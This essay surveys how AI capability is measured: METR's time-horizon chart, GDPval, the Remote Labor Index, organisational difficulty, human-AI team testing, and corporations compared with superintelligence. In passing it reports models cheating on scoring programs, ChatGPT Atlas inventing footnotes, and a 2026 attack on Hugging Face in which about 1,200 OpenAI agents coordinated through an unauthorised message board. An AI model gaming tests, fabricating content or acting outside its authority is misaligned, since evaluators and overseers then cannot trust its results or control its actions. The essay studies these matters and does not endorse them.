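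In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus answered claims that Mythos had "broken" the chart. He pointed out that the chart breaks only if 50 percent success is enough, and that the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80 or 95 percent. This is a good point about the tasks, since Mythos has an 80 percent horizon of only about 4 hours. But METR calculates both horizons from one fitted curve, so a shortage of long tasks also makes the 80 percent figure less certain.

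Adding longer tasks also requires timing people on them. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Four attempts would cost at least $32,000, and some would probably fail. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for a month to take part. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR already lacks usable human times for 29 percent of its tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead. These include most of the longest tasks, so human time is least reliable as a unit for the tasks needed to measure the strongest models.

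The times that METR did measure may be wrong in either direction. METR thinks they are probably too long, because its programmers start each task unfamiliar with the project, like a new hire, while a professional would already know it. ErnestScribbler found an error in the other direction. METR drops people's attempts when they fail after many hours, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for these failures raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample of its researchers' peers. A different sample could change the horizons, but it would change their growth rate only if it changed the times for long and short tasks by different proportions.

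Cheating by the AI also makes these measurements less certain. A model can sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, so METR searches for suspicious runs and has people review them. Suppose that in 18 runs on four-hour tasks, a model succeeds without cheating six times, fails six times and cheats six times. If cheating counts as success, its success rate is 67 percent and its horizon is longer than four hours. If cheating counts as failure, the rate is 33 percent and the horizon is shorter than four hours. If METR discards those runs, the rate is 50 percent and the horizon is exactly four hours. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ for this kind of reason.

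In November 2026 METR published a large update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones. The strongest models can still fail at these tasks, but METR estimated how long they would take people instead of timing people doing them.

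### Whether human time measures difficulty for a machine

Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR researcher, calls human time the most useful framework for making test results intuitive. It tells a reader more than points on an index. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but thinks the whole chart rests on a flawed premise, because it uses human time to measure how hard a task is for a machine. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by hand takes a person many minutes and a computer almost no time. Human time is a useful unit only if AI fails more often at tasks that take people longer.

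In METR's software tasks, those that take people longer are mostly harder for AI too. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the results of 26 models and compared it with the human time. The relationship was strong overall but almost disappeared between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that took people half an hour were barely harder for AI than those that took a few minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. By this analysis, much of the increase from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 minutes may have been easier than it looks. The analysis also undermines Lee's suggestion that GPT-5 could do tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2 could, because that figure compares how long the tasks take people, not how difficult they are for AI.

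Outside software, the time a task takes a person can be a much weaker predictor of whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time was a poor guide to AI's success at understanding videos, and another group's similar finding for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The claim that "AI has a 12-hour horizon" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the tasks, as is the claim that AI is at "human level."

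Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and rescaled the numbers to fit METR's chart. The two sets of points were almost identical. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how fast software ability has grown, even if the hours on its axis are sometimes misleading.

### What a task of one person-year means

METR counts work as a long task only if it doesn't split easily into independent pieces. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Fixing a complex system is a better example of a long task when each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

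This rule is clear for tasks of a few hours but hard to apply to a year of work, because people usually do such projects in teams. Suppose twelve engineers build a program in a month and spend a quarter of their time in meetings and explaining their work to each other. Their employer pays for twelve person-months, but the work itself took nine, and a single AI system might not need the meetings. If the project consisted of twelve separate parts, METR's rule would make it a one-month task done twelve times. One engineer working alone would have to learn what the other eleven already knew, and might need two years or never finish. All these answers are reasonable, and they range from one month to two years.

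During a year-long project, employees also get feedback from managers, ask customers what they want and change the plan when the first version disappoints. METR's tasks involve no such exchanges, so a one-year horizon could mean that a model matches either an employee who gets this help or one who works alone for a year. As tasks get longer, the time they take a person comes to depend on how an organisation divides its work as well as on how fast the person works.

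### The claim that horizons already reach years

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that METR's figures greatly understate what AI can do on one kind of software task. These tasks are easy and cheap to check and don't need many new ideas, such as writing a replacement for an existing program. The post estimates that the 50 percent horizon on such tasks was between a month and several years in March 2026, and forecasts a horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026.

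The explanation is plausible because an AI system can write tests for the program, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat this for as long as its budget lasts. A bad decision does little harm if a test later exposes it. The researcher spent an hour or two on instructions, then tried this on two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. The AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One result matched or beat a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code.

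These trials support the claim that AI can do months of this kind of work with little help. They are weaker evidence for a horizon of years, because the AI made a lot of progress on both projects but finished neither to the standard required to pass METR's tests. Nobody timed people on the projects, and the post doesn't identify them, so other researchers can't check the estimates of their length. When the researcher tried a hard AI research task that was also easy to check, the AI made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. It was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

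If the claim is right, human time will become a less useful measure even for tasks that people can be timed on. In the post's forecast, the 90 percent horizon for these tasks is only hours or days. Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of two working years, or 4,000 hours, and a 90 percent horizon of 16 hours. On a curve like METR's, doubling the length of a task would reduce the model's odds of success by only about a quarter, compared with a half for the invented model above. A task's length would then be a poor predictor of whether the model could do it. In the extreme case, an AI that notices and repairs all its mistakes could handle a task of any length, so its horizon would be infinite.

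### What well-specified tasks leave out

The tasks that suit this method differ from much of what people do at work. Witkin lists differences that METR acknowledges: METR's tasks have answers that a program can score, don't involve working or competing with others, rarely require economy with a scarce resource, and rarely punish a mistake severely. Lee adds that in workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and that people may disagree about whether somebody has done it well. METR found that AI performs worse on messier tasks and scores substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

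METR tried to cover some of this missing work in the November update. According to Newsroom America, it asked models to design new tests of AI and had its own researchers score the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of judgment, and METR's staff may have particular tastes in test design, but the results fit the Redwood researcher's complaint that poor judgment was the main obstacle in his own projects.

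The measured length of a task also depends on whose time is used. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with records of real tasks inside AI companies. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He also notes that an expert in the relevant field may be up to ten times as fast as the programmers METR timed. If the companies measured tasks by such experts' time and the full factor of ten applied, the extrapolated horizons would be only about three and four times as long. Much of the apparent conflict could then come from measuring tasks by different people's time.

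### Why an hour of work is not like horsepower

A unit can remain in use after people stop needing the comparison it was based on, as horsepower has. The engineer James Watt used it in the 1780s to sell steam engines to customers who had been using horses, and he set it at 33,000 foot-pounds of work a minute. People still buy cars by horsepower, though few know how much a horse can pull. Human working time could likewise remain a familiar name for a level of AI ability that no person has.

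The comparison with horsepower is flawed because engineers can measure horsepower without a horse, while METR still has to time people. Ten small engines can also replace one that is ten times as powerful, if they can be connected, but an AI that can do ten one-hour tasks may be unable to do one ten-hour task. Engines did not make horses stronger, but AI tools make programmers faster, so the same task may take fewer human hours next year.

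METR could solve the last problem by keeping the times it has already measured fixed, much as Watt fixed the value of one horsepower. It could also place longer tasks on the scale by comparing how often AI models succeed at them, without timing anyone. Nguyen and Fithian offer methods that could help with this, but they see no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the pattern of the shorter ones. A "10,000-hour" task on such a scale might take a person 2,000 hours or 50,000. The scale would still rank models, but an employer could no longer use it to judge how much work a model could take over, which was the main advantage of using human time.

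METR has also tried measuring in money, which can be added up. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI is cheaper. METR tested the idea on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each one percent gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, and described this figure as very uncertain. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The measure includes the cost of computing as well as labour, and it counts partial progress. But it works only if people are still better value above some budget, so an AI that was cheaper at every budget would have no expenditure horizon.

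## Comparing AI with professionals at work

Employers can only guess from scores on puzzles, proofs and timed programming tasks what AI could do in their own offices. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which measures progress directly by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson wanted general systems that could learn these jobs, so a machine built for one job, such as a combine harvester, would be little progress towards his goal.

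OpenAI's charter defines AGI in similar terms, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The two standards can give different results. The cheap but slightly worse hairdressing AI in AI Impacts' example might do the job acceptably without outperforming a hairdresser. Both standards also leave open how to add up different kinds of work, for example by jobs, hours or pay.

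The share of work machines can do also depends on whether cost matters. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. They are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. For physical work, the gap between Grace's any-cost machine and her human-cost machine could therefore last decades.

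### Blind comparison with experts

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced GDPval, a test of office work. To build it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (*GDPval*, 2025) took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product. Within these, they chose 44 mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request and any files needed. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

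For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The graders could sometimes guess which work was the AI's, because OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally identified itself by name.

A model's score is the share of comparisons in which the grader judged its work at least as good as the professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 led the first round with 47.6 percent. Because ties count toward the score, a model can reach 50 percent while losing more comparisons than it wins. For example, a model that wins 30 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 50 scores 50 percent. Two equally good professionals with that many ties would each score 60 percent.

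Disagreement between graders also distorts the score. Two graders agreed only 71 percent of the time. If one piece of work in each pair was always better and graders made mistakes independently, each grader would have picked the wrong one about 18 percent of the time. A model better than the professional on 30 percent of tasks would appear to win 37 percent, and a model better on every task would appear to win only 82 percent.

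Patwardhan and colleagues argue that GDPval has no upper limit, because they can replace the professional's work with a stronger model's as the baseline. Experts would still judge the work, so the comparisons could continue only as long as they could tell which of two superhuman pieces of work was better.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 had matched the experts and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better. AI models therefore reached parity within five months of OpenAI's announcement.

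Some of the early scores may have rewarded good presentation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 45 to 48 percent for PDFs, spreadsheets and slides but 14 percent for plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout, while GPT-5 was more accurate. Different occupations produce different kinds of files, though, so the format may not explain the gap.

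### What checking costs

An employer who uses AI also has to find out whether its work is good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time a task takes if an expert tries the model once, checks the result and redoes the task if the model's work is worse than their own:

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the model's time, R the time for checking, w the model's win rate and H the time the expert would need alone. On average, experts needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to check one. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39 percent, so

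T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it this way would save only about 11 percent of the expert's time. The older GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5 percent, would have made the expert slower. Even with a model that won every time, the total would be about 114 minutes, nearly all of it spent checking, so the expert would be only 3.6 times as fast. The estimate is somewhat unfair to AI, because experts would probably get quicker at checking with practice, and offices often review people's work too.

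Employers could save more by skipping the checks if the model's failures were mild. When experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated about half of its attempts acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and preferred GPT-5's version in 23 percent of cases. They rated 29 percent unusable, including about 3 percent that could have been catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Since GPT-5 lost about 61 percent of comparisons, roughly 18 percent of all its work was unusable, including about 2 percent that could have been catastrophic. Nobody rated the professionals' work this way, so it is unclear how much worse GPT-5 was.

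### Complete freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI on whole projects that clients might pay a freelancer to do. They hired 358 freelancers with experience on the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work. The final set of 240 projects combines work from these samples with some projects from elsewhere, and includes architecture, video production, game development and data analysis. The AI gets the same brief and files as the freelancer did. Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

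| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Office tasks from 44 occupations | Freelance projects in 23 categories |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Judges | Experts in the same occupation | Trained evaluators taking a client's view |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1.7% |
| Best system in first results | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | probably above parity | 4.2% |

The best score on the freelance projects has since risen from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's Jack Clark. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* lists Claude Fable 5 as the leader, followed by Opus 4.8 with 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 with 6.3 percent.

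The large gap between the two tests has several possible causes. The freelance projects take four times as long on average, and many involve video or three-dimensional models, which the early systems handled badly. Mazeika and colleagues describe an eight-second video submitted for a project that required eight minutes, and a house that looked different from one view to the next. About 18 percent of the AI systems' submissions had corrupted files, and 36 percent were incomplete. The systems did much better at editing audio, making logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts, so a company whose work was mostly reports and charts would learn little from the overall score.

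The result also depends on whether projects are counted equally or weighted by price. Manus, the best system in the first round, completed 2.5 percent of the projects but earned only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 percent, because it succeeded at cheaper projects. OpenAI's definition is about economic value, and by that measure Manus was only about half as close to the goal as it was by number of projects.

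The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4 percent of the time, which Mazeika and colleagues take as a sign of high reliability. But almost every project failed in the first round, and two evaluators who each accepted a random 3 percent of projects would also agree about 94 percent of the time. Agreement between evaluators will be more informative now that systems pass more often, though Mazeika and colleagues expect it to fall as AI submissions become more complex.

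### Why parity on tasks has not meant parity in jobs

Epoch AI argues that GDPval failed as an early warning of automation, because models matched the experts while the economic effects of AI remained muted. This is weak evidence against the test, because slow adoption would also keep those effects muted. Epoch AI was writing only a few months after models reached parity, and Patwardhan and colleagues point out that inventions such as electricity took years or decades to spread through the economy.

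Epoch AI's attempt to automate one of its own jobs is better evidence. An employee there chose three tasks that he or his colleagues had already done and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each one. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of the website's predictions were badly wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that still had so many small errors after about forty comments that he would rather have started again. The third task, copying a finished article to two websites, usually took him two hours and was mostly tedious. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to one of the sites but made up the footnotes.

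This was one person's judgment of three tasks, based on models that are now several generations old. He gave AI even odds of managing the three tasks by dates ranging from late 2027 to early 2029, but he didn't expect to lose his job when it did. For example, if AI became better at preparing questions for Epoch AI's podcast, the staff would focus on asking good follow-up questions during the conversation. A job can change in this way for years, so a test based on its current tasks may predict its disappearance too early.

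Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* explains why the same process is a problem for Nilsson's test. Once AI can do a task cheaply, people stop advertising for somebody to do it, and job descriptions shift towards what AI can't do. The share of currently advertised work that AI can do could therefore stay close to zero however capable AI becomes. The Remote Labor Index avoids this by keeping its 240 projects fixed, but clients may stop wanting that kind of work. It takes two percentages, one from a fixed set of work to show how AI has improved and one from an updated set to show what people are still needed for.

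Reliability also matters more in a job than in a single task. If 18 percent of GPT-5's work was unusable and its failures were independent, it would have had about a one in seven chance of completing ten tasks in a row without a failure. A colleague might catch some of the bad work, but checking also takes someone's time.

GDPval also leaves out some of the work that comes before a task, because its requests explain what the client wants and where to find the relevant information. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42 percent of their original length, removing some of this help, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the context.

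### Organisational difficulty

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general explanation. It distinguishes technical difficulty from organisational difficulty. Technical difficulty remains even when a worker has a clear objective, all the materials and permission to act. Organisational difficulty comes from having to get these things from other people. Giving a routine dose of medicine is technically simple, but a nurse can't do it until a physician has ordered the medicine and a pharmacist has checked it. Solving a hard engineering problem from a complete specification is technically difficult but organisationally easy.

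Barres and colleagues describe work in an organisation in four layers. The table applies these layers to one of their examples, in which a human resources employee has to determine colleagues' official start dates after a merger.

| Layer | What it covers | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of work | Who knows what, who may decide, what depends on what, and when | A handbook, a merger agreement and an outside consultant give conflicting information |
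| Coordination requirements | What people must do because of that structure | Collect the information and resolve the conflicts before the deadline |
| Governance mechanisms | The rules, channels and authority available for doing so | A procedure for deciding which document takes priority |
| Performance outcomes | Whether the result is right and the worker reached it properly | The correct dates, on time, without revealing confidential information |

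Barres and colleagues checked the papers behind 522 prominent AI benchmarks for six dimensions of the structure of work: dependence on other tasks, information, authority, timing, incentives and changing conditions. Only 118 papers, or 23 percent, claimed to include any of these in the test itself, and 81 measured performance on one separately. The papers for GDPval and the Remote Labor Index claimed none, since in both benchmarks the AI works alone with its materials supplied. Only 4 of the 522 benchmarks required knowledge held by colleagues. Coverage rose from one of 49 benchmarks published before 2023 to a third of those from 2026.

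These counts have limits. Claude Opus 5.5 did the classification from papers, which may not describe everything in a test. Two of the four researchers work at Mercor, which sells expert-made training data and tests to AI companies and could benefit from demand for a new kind of test. The finding is also mainly about which tests get attention, because organisational tests exist outside the prominent set. Among 523 conference papers that presented organisational or game-based benchmarks, 77 percent claimed at least one of the dimensions.

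Prominent tests leave out organisational difficulty, but this doesn't prove that AI is bad at handling it. Barres and colleagues themselves cite the attack on the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board that nobody had authorised. The agents could evidently coordinate, but they didn't respect anyone's authority. Barres and colleagues therefore distinguish the ability to navigate an organisation from proper conduct within it.

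How long organisational difficulties will hold AI back depends partly on where they come from. Some come from the work itself. For example, a second check on a dose of medicine is useful whenever the first worker, nurse or machine, can make mistakes. Others exist because people keep information in their heads or in separate filing systems, and a company could remove them by reorganising around AI. Barres and colleagues expect organisations of AI agents to face similar problems of information and authority, but these may not be equally hard for agents and people.

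Choosing a fair human baseline for this kind of test would be difficult. An employee who has been at the company for ten years knows whom to ask, while an expert from another company might do as badly as the AI on the first day. Comparing the AI with the long-serving employee would show whether it could replace that person immediately. Comparing it with a new recruit, after both had spent three months in the company, would better measure its ability to learn the job.

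### Measuring people and AI together

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, want researchers to test how much better people do with AI, as well as whether AI can do a task instead of them. They argue that tests which reward AI for beating people encourage developers to build replacements for workers. This is plausible, because developers do try to improve their scores on popular tests. But companies would have a financial reason to replace workers however AI was tested.

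A stronger reason to test teams is that their performance is hard to predict from separate scores for people and AI. Patwardhan and colleagues assume in their formula that the expert always notices when the AI's work is worse, but people may accept bad work or reject good work. Kulveit and colleagues cite research by Bansal and others showing that the most accurate AI isn't always the best partner, since people may find its mistakes harder to anticipate. They also cite a study by Chen and Chan in which AI feedback helped non-experts with creative work, while AI drafts made experts' work worse.

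Kulveit and colleagues would measure how well the team does the task, how smoothly the partners work together, and what happens to the person, including how much they learn and whether they trust the AI when they should. Their proposed first experiment would use real problems from open-source software projects. Some programmers would work alone, some would work with an AI live, and others would hand work back and forth with it. In a fourth group, AI systems would work alone.

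The experiment therefore keeps both the human score and the AI score as controls, and no longer treats the human score as a threshold for the AI to pass. The table uses invented scores out of 100 to show how the results of such an experiment could change as AI improves.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Gain over the person | Gain over the better one alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early AI | 60 | 40 | 68 | 8 | 8 |
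| Better AI | 60 | 75 | 80 | 20 | 5 |
| Much better AI | 60 | 95 | 93 | 33 | −2 |

As AI improves, a team's gain over the person working alone keeps growing, even after the person has begun to lower the team's score. Someone who copied every answer from the strongest AI would gain 35 points while contributing nothing. Comparing the team with the better of the two working alone shows whether the partnership is still worthwhile, but once the AI is ahead, the person's solo score no longer affects the comparison. Chess teams reached the point where human partners no longer helped the strongest engines. Team scores therefore postpone the problem of AI outgrowing human baselines in some kinds of work, but they can't solve it.

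Testing teams of people and AI is also slow and expensive, and the results depend on how skilled the participants are at using AI. Kulveit and colleagues would keep ordinary tests of AI on its own for quick screening and use AI simulations of people for some early team tests. They accept that these simulations probably understate people's biases, tiredness and variety, so they would still use real participants to test systems close to release.

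The measures of what happens to people will remain useful however capable AI becomes. In the software experiment, programmers would solve a separate set of problems without AI before and after working with it. If they did worse the second time, working with AI might be weakening their skills, even if the AI could already solve every problem in the set.

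## Whether corporations are already superintelligent

An organisation can do things that none of its members could do alone, so some people conclude that superhuman intelligence has long existed. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, the economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research said in a November 2025 talk at Harvard that superintelligence has been here for thousands of years in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because all of these have capabilities that people lack on their own.

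One of Weyl's examples was Kaizen, a system that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Managers gave line workers carefully chosen information about the rest of the production process, which helped them improve their own step. He also stressed common knowledge, meaning things that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", each onlooker can see that the emperor is naked, but they only realise that the others see it too when a child laughs. Weyl praised Polis, a tool that Taiwan's government has used to show people what opposing camps have in common.

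These examples support only the narrower claim that the same people can achieve more when information reaches them in a better way. They don't compare an institution's intelligence with a person's. Having capabilities that individuals lack is also a weak test of superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* points out that ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one, and that a trivia team may answer more questions than any of its members could. Few people would call the trivia team superintelligent. Weyl's main concern was how engineers build AI. He thinks systems designed apart from people become both dangerous and less useful, which could be true whether or not corporations are superintelligent.

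### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom distinguishes three ways in which a system could be superintelligent, and a corporation does very differently on each.

| Form | Bostrom's definition | Whether a corporation has it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Does what a human mind can do, but much faster | No |
| Collective | Many smaller intellects whose combined performance in many general areas vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system | It has the structure, but not the level |
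| Quality | At least as fast as a human mind and far more intelligent in kind | Doubtful |

No existing corporation can be a collective superintelligence by this definition, because a corporation is itself a current cognitive system. A company could still be far more capable than one person. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, calls corporations strong examples of collective intelligence because they can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once.

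The same website notes that no number of people could program an operating system in one minute. Companies are often slower than their employees. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from the American retailer Target. An employee can react at once, but only at human speed. Any extra intelligence from the company went into its procedures months or years earlier, so the company can respond quickly and cleverly only to events it has prepared for.

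Quality is the hardest of the three to judge. AISafety.info suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent Einstein's theory of general relativity. This is plausible, but nobody can test it, and Einstein did not work alone. He used geometry that nineteenth-century mathematicians had developed, and his friend Marcel Grossmann helped him apply it.

Bostrom says a loosely organised group can't solve problems that have many interdependent parts and no way to check each step separately. He thinks these may include some scientific breakthroughs, works of art and strategic decisions. A reader of AISafety.info's article replied that sufficiently clever organisation might let many ordinary minds imitate a greater one. In principle it could, since enough people could play superhuman chess by carrying out a chess program's instructions on paper. But a game would take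 absurdly long, and the skill would come from the program.

### Work that divides and work that doesn't

In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky replies that how far a corporation can outperform its individual members depends on how well a task divides into parts that people can do at the same time. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can work on different parts of it. At Go in 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have let its strongest player choose the moves, but it would probably not have played much better than that player, and the world champion would have won.

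A simple formula shows how quickly extra people stop helping. If a project has S hours of work that must happen in sequence and D hours that divide perfectly among n people, it takes

T = S + D/n

hours. Suppose a project takes one person 1,000 hours, of which 100 must happen in sequence. Ten people need 190 hours, a hundred need 109, and a million still need slightly more than 100. A single worker who was ten times as fast would finish in 100 hours, just ahead of the million. The formula is too kind to large teams in one way, because it leaves out the time they spend communicating. It is unfair to them in another, because it assumes that one person could do all the work. Nobody could learn everything that goes into an airliner, so Boeing also gains from employing specialists.

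Yudkowsky thinks that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee. He offers no measurements, and hindsight makes the claim look stronger than it is. In a company with 50,000 employees, somebody will nearly always have favoured the decision that turned out to be right. That person was better at strategy than the company only if they would also have been right about the next ten decisions.

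He also applies a stricter test, instrumental efficiency, which a system passes if no person can find a better way to reach its goals than the one it chooses. Companies clearly fail this test. A commenter on AI Impacts' article observes that a company's share price often rises when it fires its chief executive or abandons a mistake that outsiders had noticed years before. But the commenter concedes that chess programs far better than any human don't fully meet the standard either. The Go program KataGo also fails it, because it makes mistakes with rings of stones. A company that fails the test could therefore still be superhuman at some task.

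The dispute matters partly because people use the comparison to argue that superintelligent AI would be no more dangerous than large companies. Yudkowsky rejects this inference for reasons that don't depend on who is better at strategy. A company's staff think at human speed, have their own interests, and might refuse to carry out a plan that would harm them. An AI system could run much faster and make copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. AI Impacts concludes only that institutions provide a long record of attempts to control intelligences more capable than one person, and it warns that digital systems may be very different.

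### Kasparov against the World

Yudkowsky cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, playing White, defeated a team that anyone could join. Microsoft (1999), which hosted it on its MSN website, reported that more than 58,000 people from over 75 countries voted during the four-month game. The team had 24 hours to vote on each move and played the one with the most votes. Under the rules in Microsoft's *World Chess Champion Garry Kasparov Makes First Move Against World Team* (1999), voters could choose a move suggested by one of four coaches or enter their own. The coaches were strong players aged 14 to 19: Etienne Bacrot, Florin Felecan, Irina Krush and Elisabeth Pähtz.

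The group that analyzed the game was much smaller. Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, wrote that about 5,000 people usually voted and that 90 to 95 percent of them saw only the moves the coaches recommended. The rest met on a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became regular and respected analysts. Krush, who was 15, collected their best ideas in a public tree of possible moves and replies. From move 10 to move 50, the World played her recommendation every time.

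Voting was better at removing bad ideas than at producing good ones. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves. If half of 5,000 voters had each picked a legal move at random, each move would have received about 83 votes. If the other half had split evenly between two sensible suggestions, those two moves would have received another 1,250 votes each. Scattered mistakes therefore did little harm, even though 2.4 percent of the votes on one turn were for illegal moves. But a vote can't choose a move nobody has thought of, and it doesn't protect against a mistake many people share.

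The World lost the game on move 54, in a position that computers later proved was drawn. Krush and much of the bulletin board favoured advancing a pawn, which lost, while the other three coaches recommended moves that would have held the draw. The team usually chose between moves by following Krush, and this method failed when she was wrong.

Four moves later, her recommendation arrived late because of email problems, and a weaker move won the vote. On move 59, Microsoft threw out the result because people had voted more than once. The team resigned on 22 October, after 62 moves, when 51 percent voted to resign.

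In *Kasparov versus the World*, the physicist Nielsen makes the best case for the team. None of its members was as strong as Kasparov, but together they played one of the strongest games in history, even though he could read much of their discussion. Nielsen concludes that large groups can solve creative problems well beyond any member's reach. Some of his readers, including people who had voted in the game, replied that it was really Kasparov against Krush and a few strong players, with everyone else following them. One estimated that Krush was rated 300 to 400 points below Kasparov. In ordinary games, a player that far behind can expect about 9 to 15 points out of 100, so holding a draw until move 54 was impressive. But the same reader pointed out that weaker players do much better when they have a day for each move and can consult books. Krush never played Kasparov alone under those conditions,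 so we can't tell from the game how much the other 58,000 people added.

Kasparov, like the World, had human advisers and a chess program, so the game wasn't a clean test of an individual either. Strong players have faced crowds in other games too. The table is a partial list, and some details come from Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*.

| Year | Player | Opponents | Result |
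|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Anatoly Karpov | Internet voters | Karpov won |
| 1999 | Garry Kasparov | More than 58,000 voters | Kasparov won |
| 2002 | Magnus Carlsen, aged 11 | Users of a Norwegian news site | Draw |
| 2014 | Magnus Carlsen | The Norwegian public | Carlsen won |
| 2024 | Viswanathan Anand | About 70,000 players | Anand won |
| 2025 | Magnus Carlsen | More than 143,000 players | Draw |

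The crowds drew two of these six games and won none. This fits Yudkowsky's view that the work of playing chess is hard to divide among many people, although six games under different rules are weak evidence.

The 2025 game also came close to ending early. *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* (TarjeiJS) reports that on turn five, 35 percent of the crowd voted for a move that would have lost a piece, and that it fell only 700 votes short of being played. The starting position was randomised, so the crowd had no standard opening to copy, and thousands of people fell for the same tempting move. Carlsen said that after that, they "didn't give me a single chance".

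### What experiments on groups have found

Researchers have also given groups and individuals the same tasks under controlled conditions. AI Impacts collected several of these studies in a survey it calls incomplete.

| Study | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon, 1924 | Estimating an object's weight | Group averages beat individuals, and larger groups did better |
| Shaw, 1932 | Reasoning and word problems | Groups of four succeeded much more often |
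| Gurnee, 1936 | Learning mazes | Groups were faster and made fewer false moves |
| Thorndike, 1938 | Vocabulary, limericks and crosswords | Groups did better at everything except making crosswords |
| Taylor and Faust, 1952 | Twenty questions | Groups did better, but four people did no better than two |
| McHaney and colleagues, 2015 | Detecting deception | Groups that had worked together before beat new ones |

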